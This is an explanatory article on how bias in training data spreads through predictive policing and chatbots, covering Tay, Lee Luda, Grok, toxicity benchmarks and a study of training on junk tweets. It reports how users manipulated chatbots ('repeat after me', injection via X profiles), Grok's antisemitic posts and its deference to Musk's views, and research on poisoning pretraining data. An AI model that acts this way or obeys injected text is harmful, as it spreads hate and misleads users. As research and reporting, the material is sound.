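# Bias in training data and how it spreads: toxic chatbots and predictive policing

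## How skewed data becomes skewed output

Bias in training data is a systematic skew in the examples a machine-learning system learns from. Software that learns from records of what people did or wrote tends to reproduce the skew in those records, and sometimes makes it worse. Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of system. One is chatbots that learn from social-media text. A notorious early case is Microsoft's Tay, which was posting racist abuse within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016. The other is predictive policing systems, which use statistical models of past records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved.

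A machine-learning system gets its rules from examples, called training data, rather than from a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this works in neural networks, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. When the model makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights, so that it does better. After enough examples, the weights hold the patterns in the data. This procedure does not distinguish patterns that are true of the world from patterns that only reflect how people collected the examples.

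The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) lists four meanings of "bias" in its study *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), and two matter here. In law, bias usually means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as ethnic origin or sex. In statistics, it means a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. The study stresses that a statistical gap need not amount to discrimination, and it helps to find the gap before arguing about who is treated unfairly as a result.

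### Two ways for records to go wrong

Selection bias is the skew that results when some cases are more likely than others to enter the data. A bank that trains a model on repayment histories has them only for the applicants it accepted. If its loan officers used to turn down good borrowers from one part of town, the bank has no records that could reveal the mistake. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a paper on fair decision-making, treats this as the "selective labels problem". A label is the answer that a model is trained to predict.

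Label bias arises when the value recorded in the data is a poor proxy for what people want to measure. American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. They want to know whether the defendant will commit a crime, but the data behind the score show only whether police arrested earlier defendants again. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites research from Seattle in which the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same.

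Arrest data are more misleading for some crimes than for others. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that surveys suggest white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the same paper finds, on limited evidence, that uneven enforcement is not a major factor. Training only on violent arrests might therefore reduce the bias, but there are far fewer of them. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between how much data there is and how meaningful it is. It blames the people who choose rearrest as the target, which seems fair because algorithms don't choose their own targets.

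### Two districts with equal crime

Police records contain discovered incidents, which police were present to observe, and reported incidents, which a victim or witness told them about. The terms come from Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017). Their paper, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, also proved that a forecasting system can go permanently wrong when it relies on discovered incidents. Reports do not depend directly on where police patrol, but they are also incomplete. FRA notes that people's willingness to report varies with the type of crime and the victim's social position, and that police do not record everything they hear. Criminologists call the unrecorded crimes the dark figure, and they estimate it by asking a random sample of the population what crimes they have suffered.

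In a hypothetical city, two districts have 100 crimes each, and police record only the crimes they observe. They observe 10% of the crimes in the west and 30% in the east, because more officers patrol the east. The records therefore contain 10 western crimes and 30 eastern ones. A model that reproduces this data places 30 out of 40, or 75%, of the city's crime in the east, although the true share is 50%.

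The model *inherits* the skew in its data, reproducing the 75% share without adding any error of its own. A department that then sends 75% of its patrols east is treating the east as three times as criminal as the west, based on data that reflect where it patrolled before.

*Amplifying* happens when somebody turns the estimate into a decision. If the rule is to send every patrol to the district with the highest estimate, the east gets 100% of the police, even though its estimate is still 75%. Milder versions of this rule are common. Hot-spot policing, for example, sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime, which can be found with simple counts or maps and no machine learning. If the list has room for twenty places, the twenty-first gets no extra patrols, even if its count is almost as high.

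*Looping* begins when the new patrols produce the next records. A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from or reads. Suppose that the share of crimes observed is proportional to the number of officers, and that a 25/75 split of officers produced the 10% and 30% observation rates. A department that keeps allocating officers in proportion to its records will observe 10 and 30 crimes every month, so the skew will persist without growing. A department that sends everyone east will observe 40 crimes there each month and none in the west. Its running totals will become 10 and 70 (87.5% in the east), then 10 and 110 (92%), then 10 and 150 (94%), while the west continues to have 100 crimes a month, all unrecorded. This is runaway feedback, a loop that drives an estimate away from the truth however much data anyone collects.

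In principle, there is a simple correction, which is to divide each count by the chance of observation: 10 ÷ 0.10 = 100, and 30 ÷ 0.30 = 100. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. *Don't Throw it Away!* points out that when the chance is small, a few cases get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. Where there are no patrols, the chance is zero and there are no counts to divide. Police also rarely know these chances, since they would already need to know how much crime there was.

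More detail about each case doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose two men have three arrests each, one in the eastern district, where an offence has a 30% chance of being caught, and one in the western district, where the chance is 10%. Three arrests suggest about ten offences for the eastern man and about thirty for the western man, so the western man has probably offended more. But past conduct is only a loose guide to future conduct, and each future offence is three times as likely to get the eastern man arrested. A model that predicts arrests and has the district among its inputs will therefore tend to rank him, correctly, as more likely to be arrested, even though the western man is more likely to offend. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved, roughly, that a modeller should drop an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates one way with the recorded label and the opposite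 way with the true outcome. But nobody observes the true outcome, so they had to simulate the offending when they tried the idea on 25,918 real felony cases.

FRA simulated a two-district city with equal crime in both districts and a starting patrol split of 20/80. Under a proportional rule, the split stayed at 20/80 throughout. When naive Bayes, a very simple learned classifier, made the predictions, every patrol was going to a single district after about 40 weeks. More surprisingly, the same thing happened when patrols started evenly split. In ten of these runs, each district ended up with all the patrols five times. Some runs took 75 weeks and one took more than 400. Because these runs started without any skew, the model had amplified chance fluctuations. FRA warns that its simulation contains no commander who might question an absurd allocation, so the result is evidence about the mechanism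 and not about any actual city.

### What repeated feedback does to a model

The best side-by-side measurements of the three effects come from outside policing. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) begins with a toy example of pictures of women in hospital clothes. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which are which. Two models can learn exactly the same probabilities from this data and still produce different output. A model that always gives the most likely answer will label every woman a nurse, while one that picks answers at random in the proportions it learned will label them nurses two-thirds of the time, preserving the original skew.

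The researchers then tested this on real images. In categories where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% as women. The researchers added 5,000 new pictures per round, let the current model label 80% of them, and retrained. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% of the people as women, or 95% if models had labelled only half of the new pictures. Most of the increase came from the first model, and retraining brought the share close to 100%.

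Their theorem explains when a loop stays under control. Let δ be the most by which a freshly trained model's skew can differ from the skew in its data, and let each round add *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model. If δ does not grow as the dataset grows, the model's skew never strays from the original human skew by more than

δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*.

The multiplier is 5 when 80% of the labels are machine-made and 2 when half are. A δ of 20 percentage points, as in the image test, makes the bound useless, because even a multiplier of 2 allows a rise of 40 points, which would take a 70% share above 100%. In another test, on pictures half of which showed dogs, δ was small and the share labelled "dog" rose by less than one point over 90 rounds. A steady supply of data that the model did not produce limits the feedback loop, provided the model closely reproduces the proportions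 in its training data to begin with.

Feedback can also enter a system at other points. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the feedback loops they describe by what the system's decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that mishears them |
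| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended articles shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | What the system measures about people | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default likelier |
| Model | Which results enter the training data | Police register crime only where they patrol |

The last row describes the loop in the two districts. By Pagan and colleagues' test, there is no model loop if new cases enter the training data regardless of what the system decided, because the dataset is only growing. They also found that feedback can help. In one of their simulations, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and users' later clicks completely corrected the error. But a one-off audit can miss harmful feedback. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025)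 points out that a lending system may approve two groups at equal rates at launch, but the rates may diverge later as defaults and rejections lower one group's credit scores.

### Text has no true rate

The reasoning so far assumes that there is a correct figure to measure. Each district had 100 crimes, whether or not anyone saw them, and a victim survey can get closer to that number than an arrest log can. But a survey could not establish the correct proportion of insults in a chatbot's replies.

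The people who post most on a social network are not representative of any wider group, so a corpus (a body of text for training) drawn from their posts can have selection bias in the ordinary sense. But even a perfect sample of everything people write would contain a good deal of toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or threatening language. A model that reproduced it at the natural rate would be faithful to the data and still unfit for release. Bias in a chatbot is therefore partly a judgement about what it should say. Measuring toxicity also involves judgement, because most studies use the score of a classifier, which is itself a model that learned from labelled examples.

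Taori and Hashimoto also ran their loop on text, and toxicity did not rise. They used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to complete sentences from a collection. A classifier flagged 23% of that collection as toxic, while 14.5% of the model's completions were toxic. After 13 rounds of feedback, the rate was still 14.5% when the model picked words more or less at random from its learned probabilities, and 11.5% when the software searched for the most likely continuation. That drop would count as a growing bias if the goal were to copy the data faithfully, though most developers would call it an improvement.

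### Four places a chatbot's behaviour can come from

Bias enters a patrol-forecasting model mainly through its crime records, but it can enter a chatbot through at least four channels, any of which could produce the same toxic reply.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in the manner of its sources. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, for example by using the preferences of raters who compare pairs of replies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Findings about a 2019 base model are therefore limited evidence about a current chatbot. The raters' preferences are also human data, and they carry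 any bias the raters have.

The other two channels do not change the model's weights. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before each conversation. The other is text that many chatbots retrieve during a conversation by searching the web or a social network, which is added to the model's input along with the user's question. A developer can delete a bad line from a system prompt in minutes, but changing behavior stored in the weights takes further training, so the developer needs to identify the channel before choosing a remedy.

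Each channel can also create a feedback loop, and the loops run at different speeds. A chatbot's public posts may end up in the training corpus for a later model, which takes months or years. Users' ratings of its replies may be used in the next round of post-training. Retrieval is by far the fastest, because a chatbot that posts on a social network and also searches it can retrieve its own posts, and users' replies to them, within minutes and without retraining.

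## Tay, Lee Luda and Grok: three chatbots and their users' posts

Microsoft's Tay, Scatter Lab's Lee Luda and xAI's Grok all became notorious for hateful replies that came at least partly from other people's words. Tay may have picked up language from live conversation on Twitter. Lee Luda replied with sentences from private messages that its developer had stored, and Grok read posts on X while composing its answers.

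### Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team released Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). The bot had the persona of a young American woman and talked to anyone who tweeted at it. According to Microsoft's website for Tay, the developers initially used filtered, anonymised public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, an essay on the episode, describes the plan as crowdsourcing, in which users' replies would refine the model and save Microsoft the cost of curating more data by hand.

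Tay began posting offensive messages within hours of its launch. Ingram (2016) reported the next morning that it had posted that the Holocaust never happened and used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer. It also praised Hitler. Microsoft took Tay offline after less than 24 hours.

The company gave two different explanations that Thursday. One statement, which Ingram quoted, called Tay a machine learning project and added, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." On this account, users' tweets were changing the model. In the other statement, given to eWeek and printed in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". That sounds more like the misuse of a feature, which could happen without any learning. On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised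 in a blog post for what he called a coordinated attack, and admitted an oversight. Vanian reported that Microsoft did not elaborate on what the oversight was.

At least one of Tay's features was easy to misuse. Users could get Tay to post anything by telling it to "repeat after me", according to a press article in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports about AI failures. These tweets only repeated users' words, so they are not evidence of bias in training data. Microsoft could have prevented them by removing the feature.

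The same article has an example that doesn't fit this explanation. During an unremarkable chat, someone asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody in that conversation had asked it to repeat anything. The sentence could have come from several places. Tay's original data might have contained online arguments about religion, which tend to mention Hitler. Other users' tweets that day might have changed the model. Or the software might have combined parts of stored tweets without any change to the model's weights.

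According to a second article in the AI Incident Database, Tay at first only repeated what trolls wrote and later produced offensive text when no one was goading it. That is possible, but an observer would see the same pattern if users had changed what they asked during the day.

Conversation logs would help greatly in determining whether Tay learned racism from its users, and so would repeating the question about Ricky Gervais on a copy of the model from before the launch. Microsoft published neither the logs nor the model, and it didn't explain whether or how Tay's weights changed while it was online. Tay is therefore solid evidence that a public chatbot with a copying function will attract abuse, but rather weak evidence for the claim people usually cite it for, that a model learned racism from its users in less than a day. If Tay did learn that way, there was probably also a feedback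 loop, because offensive tweets attracted more trolls, whose replies became the next examples it learned from.

Microsoft had reason to expect better because it had already launched a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which also learned from conversations with users and which the public liked. The Harvard essay attributes the difference to Tay's public setting, which exposed the learning process to trolls. This is plausible, since a troll on Twitter has an audience that someone chatting in private lacks. But the two bots also differed in language, country and internet controls, and comparing only these two bots can't separate the possible causes.

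### Lee Luda

Lee Luda is much better documented, because a regulator investigated. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Some users circulated screenshots of their chats. The Star's *S. Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech* (2021) describes screenshots in which Luda wrote that it "despised" gays and lesbians, that the people behind the #MeToo movement were "just ignorant", and that it would "rather die" than live with a disability. Screenshots are easy to fake, but Scatter Lab apologised for these remarks. It suspended the service on 12 January 2021.

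Luda's sentences came from private messages. Scatter Lab had two older apps, Text At and Science of Love. People gave Science of Love their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, and the app estimated the affection between them and the other person. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 users of the apps, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Scatter Lab had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a response database and programmed Luda to reply by picking one of them.

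So each of Luda's replies was a sentence that a young woman had once typed to somebody else, whereas current chatbots compose their own. This meant that even rare messages mattered. If only one message in 100,000 were hateful, the database would still have held a thousand of them, and the right question could have brought up any of them.

Some of Luda's hateful replies may have been harmless in their original conversations. When a user asked about transgender people, Luda answered, "Don't repeat the same question. I said I don't like them." The person who first typed that may have been talking about something else, though nobody outside the company knows. In an interview with Chea (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, pointed out that "I don't like that person" is harmless in one context and discriminatory in another. A chatbot that reuses old sentences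 puts each one into a new context. If that made a harmless sentence hateful, the fault would lie in the model's choice of reply rather than in the archive.

A word filter can't catch that kind of mistake. Scatter Lab had tried one, based on a pilot of about six months with some 2,000 people. It picked out biased and violent keywords from their conversations and banned Luda from using them. Kim told Chea this wasn't enough, because the list came from 2,000 people and 820,000 ended up talking to Luda.

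A good many of those people were testing the bot. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, worked with 609 conversations that users had posted as screenshots to a Korean fan forum between the launch and the suspension. Three Korean speakers had sorted the conversations by what the user was trying to do:

| User's purpose | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No test, just chatting | 300 |
| Technical test | 109 |
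| Raising social issues to see the reaction | 70 |
| "Taming" Luda, or playing at dating | 59 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 |
| Extracting personal information | 20 |

People post the conversations they find remarkable, so these shares don't show how all 820,000 users behaved. The annotators also disagreed fairly often about the purpose of a conversation. Still, about half of the posted conversations involved some kind of test, so Scatter Lab could hardly treat provocation as exceptional. Users could steer Luda towards a nasty reply only if that reply was already in its database, whereas Tay's copying function could repeat users' own words.

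In April 2021 the commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of the privacy law. It was the first time South Korea had penalised a company for indiscriminate use of personal data in AI. The ruling dealt with how the company got and handled its data, not with hate speech. The apps' terms had mentioned "New Service Development", and the commission decided that users could not have foreseen from this phrase that their messages would end up in a chatbot. Scatter Lab had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses before training. It had also posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. The company had collected data on about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

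In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded the users damages of up to 400,000 won each in their civil case, according to Hogan Lovells' *South Korea*, a law firm's summary of the case. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had disguised the data well enough and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research, and the company appealed.

The privacy breach and the hateful replies both happened because the chatbot reused what real people had written, so the company could address both by rebuilding it. Three days after the suspension, Scatter Lab announced that it would discard the whole response database and the model, as Asia Economy reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. ("Iruda" is another spelling of Lee Luda.) This did not cover the messages in the two apps, which the company offered to delete for users who asked.

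Luda 2.0 came out on 27 October 2022. It writes new sentences with a generative model, and Scatter Lab blocks it from using sentences people wrote, according to Seungjin Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* reports that the company trained it on new data without gender or age information. Scatter Lab also added a model that detects abusive messages from users. Luda answers these messages evasively or with a prepared line. For example, a user who attacks a minority may get the reply, "Isn't that a prejudice?"

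Scatter Lab checked a random sample of the new bot's replies and rated 99.56% of them safe, against a target of 99%. That is one unsafe reply in about 227, and the most active users had more than 300 exchanges on their first day, enough to get at least one unsafe reply on average. A random sample also measures ordinary use, so it is a poor test of how the bot responds to people trying to get a bad answer, which was a large part of the problem with the first version.

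Such people are also hard to detect. Choi and colleagues gave their 609 conversations to GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, and asked it to identify each user's purpose. It chose the right one only 38% of the time. It often labelled users as testing the bot when they weren't, and it had trouble recognising those who brought up social issues or hate speech to get the bot to agree with them. Newer models would presumably do better, but disagreements among the annotators limit how well any detector can score on this data.

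### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X (formerly Twitter). When users tag Grok in a thread on X, it replies publicly, so it reads and writes posts on the same platform. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic replies.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes Grok's most notorious posts. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok commented on the surname with the phrase "every damn time", which comes from an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. A user asked which 20th-century historical figure would best deal with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When another user asked why he would be effective, Grok described round-ups and camps. It also started calling itself MechaHitler, after a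 character in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. Musk wrote the next day that the chatbot had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that in some cases Grok brought up the Nazis without any such prompting, so the goading can't fully explain its behavior.

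People first suspected that Grok's public system prompt had caused the posts. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were well substantiated. It removed this instruction on the day of the posts. Late on Friday 11 July, xAI attributed the posts to different instructions. It said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. A third told it to write engaging replies, just like a human's.

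xAI identified these lines by ablation, which means taking parts of a system away and checking whether the behaviour goes with them. Its account of the mechanism is that the instructions made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including any hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. The offending words would then have been sitting in Grok's input, just above the question. xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

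The timing supports xAI's explanation. The behaviour began within hours of an update, and xAI could stop it by removing instructions. Training data changes too slowly to make a chatbot change overnight. The text on X had certainly changed, though. NPR notes that after buying X, Musk reinstated the accounts of avowed white supremacists and cut much of the staff who dealt with abuse, and that antisemitic posts surged.

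Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, nevertheless argued in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a new approach to pretraining or post-training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He said a developer who wants to prevent Nazi rhetoric should do it in post-training or have a separate model check the output. Relying on one line in a prompt to hold Grok back, he said, would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He allowed that Grok's pretraining data might be getting more hateful, but added that "without knowing what's in the training data, it's hard to say for sure".

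Messing spoke before xAI published its explanation. He doubted that the line about political incorrectness was the cause, and he may have been right. The Decoder found that xAI's revised prompt still included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but now required empirical evidence for them. Instructions to match the tone of a thread are much more likely to make a chatbot echo it.

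His larger point still holds, though. xAI's ablations can show that Grok posted abuse with the old lines in place and stopped without them, but they can't rule out that the underlying model made a difference, because every test used the same model. To find out, xAI would have to give the same instructions and threads to versions of Grok with different training, including one that had never seen a post from X. No one else could run that test. xAI has published its system prompts, but The Decoder complained that it still disclosed little about its training data or how it aligns its models.

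Both probably contributed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models start out from unfiltered online text and that the changes to the prompt appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it. An instruction can bring out the "every damn time" meme only if the model has already picked it up, either in training or from posts it reads. Grok's training data includes posts from X, and Musk asked X users to contribute "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements for that purpose. The replies that Czopek looked at included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines killed millions. Other researchers have tested in controlled experiments how far such posts can change a model.

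### A loop without retraining

xAI released Grok 4, a newer model, on 9 July. Within a week the company had to explain another problem, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July. If someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the internet. The search turned up a viral meme about Grok calling itself MechaHitler, and that became the answer.

This is a complete feedback loop. Users joked about Grok's posts of 8 July, the jokes spread, and a search brought them back into Grok's input. The original posts came from Grok 3, and a different model took in the jokes. xAI had been deleting the posts, but that didn't stop the thousands of people who were already talking about them.

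The loop was also harder to dilute than the training loops that Taori and Hashimoto studied. The web had no correct answer for Grok's surname, so a search found a very popular wrong answer and hardly anything that competed with it.

Willison recorded a related problem in Grok 4. When users asked what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. A post by Musk, the network's owner, could therefore shape an answer in the same way as other users' posts.

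xAI fixed both by editing prompts. It told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about its own identity or preferences, the new instructions warned that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted", and told Grok to avoid searching. xAI later extended this to cases where the user explicitly asks for a search. The repair was quick, but it was narrow, since it covered questions about Grok and left the chatbot free to read strangers' posts on every other subject.

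The weakness was still there in August 2026. Users got Grok to repeat provocative statements in public by putting them in their own X profiles, according to InternetUA (2026), which relayed a report by the magazine *Futurism*. IBTimes UK (2026) also traced the posts to a loophole involving users' profiles. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that a model was only meant to read ends up controlling what it writes. It also resembles the "repeat after me" trick of ten years earlier, except that the words now reach the chatbot indirectly, through users' profiles.

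People who want to influence a chatbot can also try to get their text into the training data of a later model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would end up in a training corpus built from web pages. They simulated the planting on archived pages to avoid contaminating live ones. About 0.13% of attempts succeeded, because most pages have no comments and filters removed much of the remaining planted text. The web is so large that this would still affect more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to one widely used corpus.

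Graf and colleagues then trained small models on data containing traces of planted text that favoured one company over a rival, and the models' preferences shifted towards that company. Post-training on clean data removed much of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. The largest had only 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading chatbot, so the size of the effect in a commercial system is uncertain. But the result means that developers can't assume the usual quality filters will keep out text written for models to learn from.

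The three incidents call for different repairs:

| Route | Incident | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Live interaction | Tay, by copying on request and perhaps by learning | Remove the copying function; screen users' messages before the model learns from them |
| Stored logs | Lee Luda | Get proper consent; discard the old database and model; train on screened data and generate new sentences |
| Text read at the time of answering | Grok | Correct the system prompt; limit what the chatbot searches for; stop it from treating posts and profiles as instructions |

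## What training on Twitter posts does to a language model

The Grok incident did not show how much training on posts from X had mattered. Researchers can test such an effect directly when a model's weights are public. They train copies of the model on different text, keep everything else the same, and give every copy the same tests.

### RealToxicityPrompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential study of web text in general, measured how much toxic text was in GPT-2's training data and how much the model produced. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. These were too many to read, so the researchers scored them with the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They counted 0.5 or more as toxic. By that standard, 4.3% of OpenAI's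 pages were toxic, compared with 2.1% in a public replica of the corpus, even though OpenAI had left out links from a list of offensive Reddit communities.

To test the models, the researchers took 100,000 sentences from the replica, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each one in half. They used the first half as a prompt and scored its toxicity separately. About 22,000 prompts were toxic and about 77,000 were not. Each model then wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt.

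GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts, and its much larger successor GPT-3 did so for 50%. These figures are high partly because each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt. If every prompt were equally risky, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough to produce the 48%. At least a third of the non-toxic prompts were also the openings of toxic sentences, since half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole but only 22,000 of the prompts were. Still, without a prompt, 33% of GPT-2's sets of 25 texts included at least one toxic text.

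The researchers then gave copies of GPT-2 further training on either toxic or non-toxic pages. On the non-toxic prompts, the rate fell from 48% to 23% after training on non-toxic pages and rose to 77% after training on toxic ones. This is good evidence that the training text caused the change. But the researchers used Perspective scores both to sort the pages and to grade the results, so some of the change may reflect text that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic.

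### What became of the benchmark

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, often without telling anyone. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023 and found that the number rated toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public comparison of language models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd for its share of toxic output. Anyone who compared a new model's score with an old published one could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the model.

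It is also unclear what a Perspective score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, note that Jigsaw set the scale using a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. A score of 0.5 therefore means that a text resembles the toxic and non-toxic halves equally. In a corpus where one page in fifty is toxic, a page with that score would have only about a one-in-fifty chance of being toxic. The 4.3% is therefore the share of pages that scored above a threshold, and people reading the same pages might judge quite a different share to be toxic. Gehman and colleagues checked 100 pages by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them, but such a small sample would contain only a few toxic pages.

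Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts. Researchers will be able to use the archive to check old results, but not to score new output on the same scale.

Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tested reasoning models on 1,200 of its toxic prompts and scored the responses with Perspective. *TriEval* (2026) instead has another language model judge the output, because Perspective can change between versions. A judge model can change too, so Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to publish its settings and system prompt. Small models can still produce toxic text after post-training. *Cleansing the Artificial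 Mind* (2026) gave four such models provocative prompts from another dataset, ToxiGen, and all four gave toxic responses more than 30% of the time.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of training on Twitter posts. They have since revised the paper to add more comparisons. They started with four models that had already been post-trained: Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 7 billion, 4 billion and 0.5 billion.

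The researchers drew on a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the content definition, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted posts into junk and high quality. Its instructions described junk as content such as conspiracy theories, clickbait and spam. Human annotators agreed with its labels 76% of the time.

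Each set came to about 1.2 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions in a pretraining corpus. The researchers mixed junk and control posts in five proportions (100%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 0% junk) and trained a separate copy of each model on each mix. The copies learned to predict the next token, as in pretraining. This kind of training makes a model worse at following instructions, so the researchers then trained every copy on 5,000 examples of instructions with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. They tuned the original model on the same examples to keep the comparison fair.

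Three of the tests matter most here. AdvBench is a set of harmful instructions, and a judge model rated how far each reply complied, on a scale up to 100. TRAIT is a multiple-choice questionnaire about what to do in everyday situations, which gives scores for personality traits such as psychopathy. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which the models answered after writing out their reasoning. Llama 3 8B changed a great deal under the engagement definition:

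| Test | Base model | Control posts only | Junk posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench risk (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy score (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| ARC-Challenge with written reasoning (higher is better) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |

### How much of the damage comes from junk

The control posts alone raised the psychopathy score by 37.5 points, about half of the rise with junk posts. They also account for about a quarter of the change on each of the other two tests. Any further training will probably do some damage, because it can overwrite what a model learned in post-training, including when to refuse. Xing and colleagues cite earlier research in which even harmless fine-tuning broke a model's safety training. The training settings also matter. With control posts alone, Llama's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, fell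 from 89.7 to 40.3 when they made each training step ten times larger than normal.

If junk caused the changes in personality, more junk should produce a bigger change. Here are Llama's results for each mix under the engagement definition:

| Share of junk | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy score | ARC-Challenge with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0 | 39.7 | 72.1 |
| 20% | 68.6 | 39.3 | 71.2 |
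| 50% | 89.0 | 29.4 | 69.3 |
| 80% | 90.6 | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| 100% | 88.8 | 75.7 | 57.2 |

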